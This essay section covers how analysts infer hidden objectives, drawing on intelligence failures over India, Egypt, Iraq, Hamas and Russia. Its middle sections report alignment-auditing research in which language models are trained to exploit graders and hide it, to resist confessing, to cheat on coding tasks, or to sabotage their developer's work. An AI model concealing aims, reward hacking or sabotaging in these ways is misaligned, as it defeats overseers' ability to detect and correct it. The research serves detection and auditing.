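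Misplaced trust in satellites had an effect separate from projection. Suppose an analyst thinks a test is as likely as not, and that satellites would detect the preparations nine times in ten. A few weeks of pictures showing no preparations would then lower the probability of a test to 9%. If India has learned to hide its work so well that satellites would detect it only two times in ten, the same pictures should lower the probability only to 44%. An analyst who understood the BJP perfectly could therefore still have been badly misled by forgetting what India had learned in 1995.

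### From surprise to "madness"

Best thinks that analysts tend to dismiss a move that looks irrational to them and then overlook signs that seem obvious afterwards. After the move surprises them, some observers conclude that the actor must be irrational or fanatical.

The sandwich-board experiment suggests how this happens. Ross and colleagues also asked the students to judge the personalities of two people, one who had supposedly agreed to wear the board and one who had refused. For each person, they added up how far the ratings on eight traits departed from average. Among students who had refused, the total was 140 for the person who agreed and 107 for the person who refused. Among students who had agreed, the totals were similar, at 120 and 125 respectively. So students who would not have worn the board themselves were more inclined to explain wearing it by the wearer's character. Governments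 judging foreign leaders are in a very different situation from students judging other students, but committing an act of war is presumably even less familiar to most analysts than wearing a sandwich board.

Egypt's decision to go to war in October 1973 looked irrational to CIA analysts because they had imagined only one way for it to fight. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay on the case by Davis, who worked at the CIA for half a century. The analysts saw Egypt and Syria mobilising, but decided that shrewd authoritarian leaders would not start a war they were bound to lose, and that Egypt could not fight until it had rebuilt its air force. Egypt encouraged this belief, while its president, Anwar Sadat, planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet surface-to-air missiles.

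Some leaders do deceive themselves or act self-destructively, as Davis points out, so irrationality can't be ruled out in advance. But if the observer allows any kind of faulty reasoning, every objective fits every act, as the theorem about planners showed. Calling an actor irrational is therefore useful only when it predicts something. For instance, a government of fanatics who ignored consequences should carry on regardless of pressure. But India called off its test in 1995 after American protests, and Vajpayee cancelled another in 1996 for fear of losing a vote. Anyone who called the 1998 tests irrational would have had to explain why the same state had weighed the consequences carefully before.

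### AI systems as observers

AI systems that interpret people's behaviour can make the opposite mistake and overestimate how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu et al., 2024) compared predictions from models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus with a large set of real human decisions. The models' predictions were closer to expected value theory, in which people choose the option with the highest average payoff, than to what people had done.

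A system that expects people to maximise their average winnings will misread ordinary caution. Suppose someone takes a certain $100 over a 50% chance of $220, which is worth $110 on average. The system has to explain this choice by another motive, such as a moral objection to gambling. It could then give bad advice to a person who merely dislikes uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues also found that the models and human judges drew highly correlated inferences about people from their choices, because human judges also tend to assume that others are rational. An analyst who asks such a model for a second opinion may therefore get an answer that repeats the analyst's own mistake. All these models are several generations old, so the result needs repeating before anyone applies it to current systems.

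### What helps

Telling people about the bias does little to reduce it. Krueger and Clement had 122 students estimate how many people would agree with each of 40 statements about themselves. Some students first read an explanation of how their own answers would distort their estimates, some saw the correct figure after every estimate, and some got both. None of this significantly reduced the bias.

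Paying for accuracy has had mixed results. Waytz and colleagues offered some of 331 Democrats and Republicans money for accurately rating the other party's motives. Without the offer, people rated hate at 5.27 and love at 3.89. With it, hate fell to 4.35 and love rose to 4.70, reversing the usual pattern of rating hate above love. These ratings were much closer to those people gave their own parties, 4.09 for hate and 4.66 for love. The paid group was also slightly more optimistic about resolving the conflict. People seem to have been able to see their opponents more generously but needed a reason to do so. Or they may have guessed that the researchers would count the flattering answer as correct.

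Heath's students also had money at stake and did badly anyway. About half of them expected to win the $10. They believed their theory about bank staff, so trying harder would only have led them to apply it more carefully. Incentives can't reveal a motive the observer has never thought of, or correct a false belief the observer sincerely holds.

Intelligence agencies have put more faith in structured methods. The best known is *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Starting from a full list should help the analyst consider objectives they would otherwise miss. The method offers less protection against assuming that the actor weighs consequences as the analyst would. An analyst convinced that sanctions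 would deter India would count them as evidence against a nuclear test.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the analysis of competing hypotheses with analysts who hadn't. The trained group was slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging across analysts, reduced the error by 61%. But the analysts were given an artificial problem with all the hypotheses supplied, so the study didn't test whether the method helps them think of new ones. Averaging wouldn't reveal a motive that every analyst had left out, either.

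Another common recommendation is to use red teams, which argue the adversary's side. Some evidence suggests that their method matters. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, asked people to predict decisions in real conflicts by imagining themselves in each party's position. The participants were right about a third of the time, hardly better than guessing. When groups acted out the conflict, with different people playing the different parties, their forecasts were right 60% of the time. An observer who imagines an adversary's position still relies on their own assumptions, while another person playing the adversary can do something the observer had not thought of. Players from the observer's own culture may still share the observer's blind spots.

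Knowing the country well should be the most direct remedy, since an expert can replace "what would I do?" with what this government has done before. But specialists have so much invested in how things normally work that they can be the last to accept a break, a problem Davis called the paradox of expertise. He offers an anecdote as illustration, not proof. In 1973 the official responsible for warnings across all the agencies twice wanted to raise the alarm about the Middle East, and twice gave way to the CIA's regional experts. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), based on many years of recorded forecasts, gives Davis's view some support, since specialists predicted events in their own field little better than well-informed outsiders did. Experts outside government can also be wrong. Best quotes a respected scholar who wrote after the 1998 election that the BJP was unlikely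 to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear".

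## Checking inferred objectives against aims that later became known

American analysts knew they had misjudged India's aims as soon as it tested nuclear bombs in 1998, but few inferences about objectives are checked so quickly.

An observer can check an inference by using it to predict what the actor will do in a new setting. If the actor is an AI system, an experimenter can plant an objective in it and see whether people who haven't been told the objective can identify it. When a regime falls or soldiers capture its files, historians can sometimes compare earlier assessments of its aims with what its leaders told one another.

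### Predicting the effect of a change

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of language models' behaviour by using them to make predictions. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B kept misdescribing a function that generates random numbers, giving the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. An investigating program produced the hypothesis that the input names, "max" and "min", caused the error. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with those names, and in one of 30 when the program renamed them "a" and "b".

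Renaming the inputs doesn't change the arithmetic, so the improvement is good evidence against the idea that Gemma can't do the arithmetic. But the improvement gives just as much support to any other explanation that predicted it, in the same way that the armed group's march in an ordinary season supports duty and investment equally as explanations.

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, planted the objective themselves. They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from *reward models*, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. It learned about supposed flaws in these graders from invented documents, then learned to exploit the flaws and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which describes a later run of the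 same test, mentions odd results such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips.

Four teams then looked for the objective. The three that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite this contrast in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* when discussing how much access auditors need.

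This evidence is weaker than it looks. The losing team had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them mattered. Even if access had made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail would be the one without it. The training data also included documents about the flaws the model was exploiting, so searching it was more like reading an actor's mail than observing its behaviour.

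Later that year Anthropic gave the puzzle to an AI investigator, which, unlike a person, can repeat it from scratch. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were both key to finding the objective.

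### Larger tests with planted behaviour

One model can't show much about auditing in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some of the behaviours are close to objectives, such as trying to make users emotionally attached, while others are habits, such as flattery. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

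It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful addition was a program that wrote the openings of many documents for the model to continue, so that the model no longer answered as an assistant. This raised success to 58% without examining the model's internals. Tools that read or altered the internals did less well, and one meant to make models more honest cut success to 22.3%, because the models began to produce confessions to faults they didn't have.

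These averages hide a large difference between easy and hard cases. The document helper succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. On models that had learned their behaviour from examples and then received the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model an AI system would resemble if it acquired a hidden aim naturally.

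Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on across hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, so that a model fitted with it would describe what it had learned. On the same 56 models, the add-on helped the investigator succeed 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best method in their comparison. The best tool in the *AuditBench* tests reached 58%, so the add-on's lead is narrow.

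In their test on a copy of the 2025 model, the model disclosed 16 of its 52 planted habits with the add-on and two without it. It never disclosed that it was trying to please the graders, so an observer would still have had to infer that objective from the habits, much as an analyst does with a foreign government.

An actor's outward behaviour can be enough to infer its objectives when it isn't hiding them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher used an automated auditor to produce about 2,100 conversations and tasks per model, read the most suspicious, and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor's summary identified only one saboteur, because averaging obscured the damning examples from the other two.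 None of the three had learned to conceal its sabotage, and one wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

Behaviour can also reveal how much an actor values something. In Alavi and Nozari (2026), *When Agents Shop for You*, an AI shopper looked for headphones on behalf of a customer whose spending limit was between $50 and $500, and a second AI system estimated that limit from the conversation with the seller. When the shopper had only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who flies a lot, the estimates rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar of the intended limit. When it had only a confidential figure, they rose by just 21 cents. The description may have revealed more partly because two language models probably share the same stereotype of a consultant. An observer can't count on sharing one with an unfamiliar actor.

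### How far planted tests can be trusted

When experimenters plant a behaviour in a model through training, they know what a tool should find, but the training can affect how easy the behaviour is to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined models from two earlier projects and found that the training had damaged some of them. One set scored 86% as well as the original model in conversation. Across 19 models from the other project, a common tool for reading models' internals revealed more of the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool can therefore fail because the test model is damaged, or succeed because the training left unusually clear traces.

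Results also depend on the auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had AI auditors invent coding tasks to see whether other models would cheat. In one pairing, the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10 when the auditor could read records of the model's past behaviour. The records themselves explained little of this, since most of the increase also appeared when the auditors saw only a short summary of a related test, which presumably gave them ideas for tempting tasks. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor didn't think of a tempting task.

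Karvonen and colleagues tested an ordinary model with nothing planted in it. They gave an AI system the record of a conversation with the model and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Three tools for reading internals did not improve the system's predictions beyond what it achieved by reading the conversation carefully, though all three had helped in planted tests. The tools often detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The internals may still be informative, since the result covers only these tools. Goyal and colleagues had better results with a narrower question, how to detect lies. In their tests on four language models, access to a single layer of internal activity was crucial, but deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

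### Comparing an agent's moves with its internal map

Evidence from inside an actor may be most useful for separating its mistakes from its aims. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move step by step across a grid to a goal square. The model made more wrong moves on larger and more maze-like grids, perhaps because it was pursuing the goal weakly, or perhaps because it had lost track of where things were.

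The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within a square or two of their real positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. An observer who saw only the moves could have mistaken these errors for evidence that the model was not trying to reach the goal.

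Some of this agreement must be luck, because on an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, and an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look correct. The reconstructed map accounted for 82.5% of the model's moves overall, against 87% for the real grid. The researchers have not shown that the map guides the moves, because the moves didn't change when they altered the activity in a single layer at the points where they had read the map.

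Even here, the assigned goal did not account for everything the model pursued. In one version the grid contained a key that opened nothing, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games that keys are important.

### Iraq before 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and said sanctions would stay in place until it did. Iraq concealed its biological weapons work for years and repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, who left in December 1998 and returned only in November 2002. American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

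Charles Duelfer, who led the search, concluded in his 2004 report that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and that Saddam Hussein's first aim was to end the sanctions. Saddam also hoped to rebuild the weapons programmes later, and he wanted Iran to keep thinking that Iraq might be dangerous, which gave him a reason to obstruct inspectors even when there was nothing for them to find.

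The figures in this table are invented, but they show why the obstruction was such poor evidence. The last column assumes that inspectors would have had a 50% chance of finding any weapons.

| What Iraq was doing | Prior | Chance that it obstructs | Probability after obstruction | Probability after inspectors find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding weapons | 50% | 90% | 79% | 65% |
| Hiding that it had none | 10% | 80% | 14% | 23% |
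| Disarmed and willing to prove it | 40% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

Obstruction is strong evidence against the idea that the government was willing to prove its innocence, but it hardly separates the first two rows, where its probability is 90% and 80%. An analyst who never considered the second row would have been 92% sure of weapons after the obstruction. The roughly 700 inspections carried out by March 2003, which found no stockpiles, are more informative. If inspectors had a 90% chance overall of finding any weapons that existed, the probability that Iraq was hiding some falls to 27%. But many analysts took the lack of finds as a sign that Iraq hid its weapons well.

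Records captured after the invasion of Iraq show how an attempt to comply could look like guilt. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the UN Security Council an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, which sounded like a cover-up. Kevin Woods and colleagues studied captured papers and interviewed former officials for the *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). They concluded that the regime was clearing out leftovers of old programmes so that inspectors would find nothing to object to.

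The captured evidence hasn't settled every question about Saddam's motives. Duelfer's team found no written plan to revive the weapons and relied on what Saddam's lieutenants understood him to want. Those lieutenants were prisoners with their own futures to consider. Saddam's fear of Iran is only one explanation for the obstruction. Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on the leaders' dilemma over sanctions and their weak control of subordinates. Saddam's own commanders had trouble reading him, and some were astonished when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons.

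Duelfer's findings also show that the agencies were wrong to think Iraq had the weapons but closer to the truth in thinking that Saddam wanted them. The public argument treated these two judgements as one.

### Hamas before October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli military's own inquiry, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had thought Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting Israel. They had also thought that heavy fighting in May 2021 had deterred Hamas from a large war.

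Some of Hamas's behaviour supported their view. Hamas stayed out when Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and again in May 2023. It also sought permits for Gazans to work in Israel and accepted money from Qatar, as a government worried about its economy would.

The evidence that officers set aside included Hamas's own battle plan. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained the plan, which it code-named "Jericho Wall", more than a year before the attack. Officers considered it beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel called the scenario imaginary. Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, had promised a crowd in December 2022 that his followers would come for Israel in a "roaring flood". Officers also underestimated what Hamas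 could do, expecting a ground attack from at most eight points on the border, whereas Hamas used more than 60 routes.

Minutes of Hamas leadership meetings explain the restraint. Israeli soldiers found them on a computer in Gaza, and The New York Times described them in October 2024. The leaders had first considered attacking in the autumn of 2022, but waited, partly in the hope of drawing in Iran and its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah. While they waited, they avoided smaller clashes so that Israel would believe Hamas wanted calm. An attacker who could wait lost very little by staying out of the fighting, so the restraint was nothing like a costly signal of peaceful aims.

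If an analyst in 2023 had put the probability of a planned invasion at 5%, the odds would have been 1 to 19. Hamas's restraint should not have changed this estimate, since Hamas would have held back whether it was deterred or waiting to attack. If the battle plan was three times as likely to exist if Hamas intended to invade than if it did not, and the matching exercise, given the plan, was twice as likely, the odds would rise to 6 to 19, or a probability of 24%. An invasion would still have seemed improbable, but few governments would leave a border thinly guarded at those odds. The factors of three and two are easier to choose in hindsight. Armies do write and rehearse plans that they never use, and an officer who thought both the plan and the exercise were routine would have kept the estimate near 5%.

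A panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the military's inquiries and reported in November 2025 that the military had failed to give warning despite holding exceptionally good intelligence. The military's chief of staff had appointed the panel, so it was not fully independent. These documents also don't establish what Hamas hoped to gain. The minutes show that it meant to attack, and they mention disrupting Israel's rapprochement with Saudi Arabia, but Hamas could also have invaded to start a regional war or free prisoners, and its leaders may not have agreed on the aim.

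### What case histories leave out

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so published cases overrepresent failed assessments. If analysts get 90 of 100 assessments right, and historians later study all ten failures but only five of the successes, two-thirds of the published cases will be failures. Acting on a correct warning can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it, as when American protests stopped India from conducting a nuclear test in 1995.

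The American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine are a recent success that can be checked, because Russia went ahead despite them. From late 2021 American intelligence agencies warned that Russia was preparing to invade, and on 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to do so. Russia invaded six days later. Troops on the border were as consistent with a bluff as with an invasion, but officials had also seen Russia move blood supplies towards the border, which an army has much less reason to do if it is bluffing. French intelligence had seen the build-up too, but General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that his services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. They appear to have expected Putin to weigh the costs as they did. The Americans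 inferred Russia's aim correctly but overestimated what it could achieve, as they expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

During the Second World War, American analysts inferred German intentions from Nazi propaganda. In *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), Alexander George compared their inferences with German records captured later and found that most of the inferences he could check were right. He drew his cases from the analysts' files rather than from a list of famous disasters, so his result is a better guide to how often such inferences succeed, at least for analysts reading propaganda in wartime.

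Captured records need as much care as intercepted messages. In September 2024 the German newspaper *Bild* reported on a leaked Hamas document, which it presented as Sinwar's strategy for the hostage negotiations. The Israeli military said mid-level officials had written it as a recommendation, and that it was not Sinwar's. Minutes may also record what leaders wanted colleagues or allies to hear. Hamas leaders who wanted Iran's help had reason to sound more ambitious than they were. The side that captures the papers also usually decides which to release.

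Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known colonial war with several possible endings. Those who were told that a particular ending was the real one thought it had been more likely all along. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures*, Jervis (2006) accordingly doubts that better analysts would have seen the truth about Iraq. He argues that the belief in Iraqi weapons was plausible on the evidence, and that the agencies' mistake was to be so sure of it.

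### Writing an assessment that can be checked

Hindsight does the least damage when the analyst has written down their judgement and reasoning before the outcome is known. The assessment should give a probability for each rival objective and leave some for a motive nobody has thought of. It should also state what the analyst assumes about the actor's beliefs and constraints, and which observations would change the judgement and by how much.

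The analyst studying the government that expelled its inspectors could write such an assessment before other states offer to leave the sacred site off the inspection list. The analyst gives the government an 80% chance of accepting if it acted from religious duty, 10% under each of the other three named motives, and 30% under an unknown one.

| Objective | Now | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
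| Build a weapon | 45% | 18% | 54% |
| Hide weakness | 13% | 5% | 16% |
| Show defiance at home | 13% | 5% | 16% |
| Obey a religious duty | 19% | 60% | 5% |
| Something else | 10% | 12% | 9% |

The table also exposes the common error of treating either answer as evidence for the same conclusion. If one answer would raise the probability of a weapon, the other must lower it. Analysts who would have counted both a find and an empty warehouse as evidence of Iraqi weapons could have caught this mistake by filling in two columns like these before the inspectors went in.

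Analysts will learn whether the government accepts the offer, even if its motive stays secret for decades. The figures in the table imply a 25% chance that it accepts. An analyst can't tell from one answer whether 25% was a good estimate, but can check the estimates over many such forecasts. If they are good, about a quarter of the events given a 25% chance should happen.
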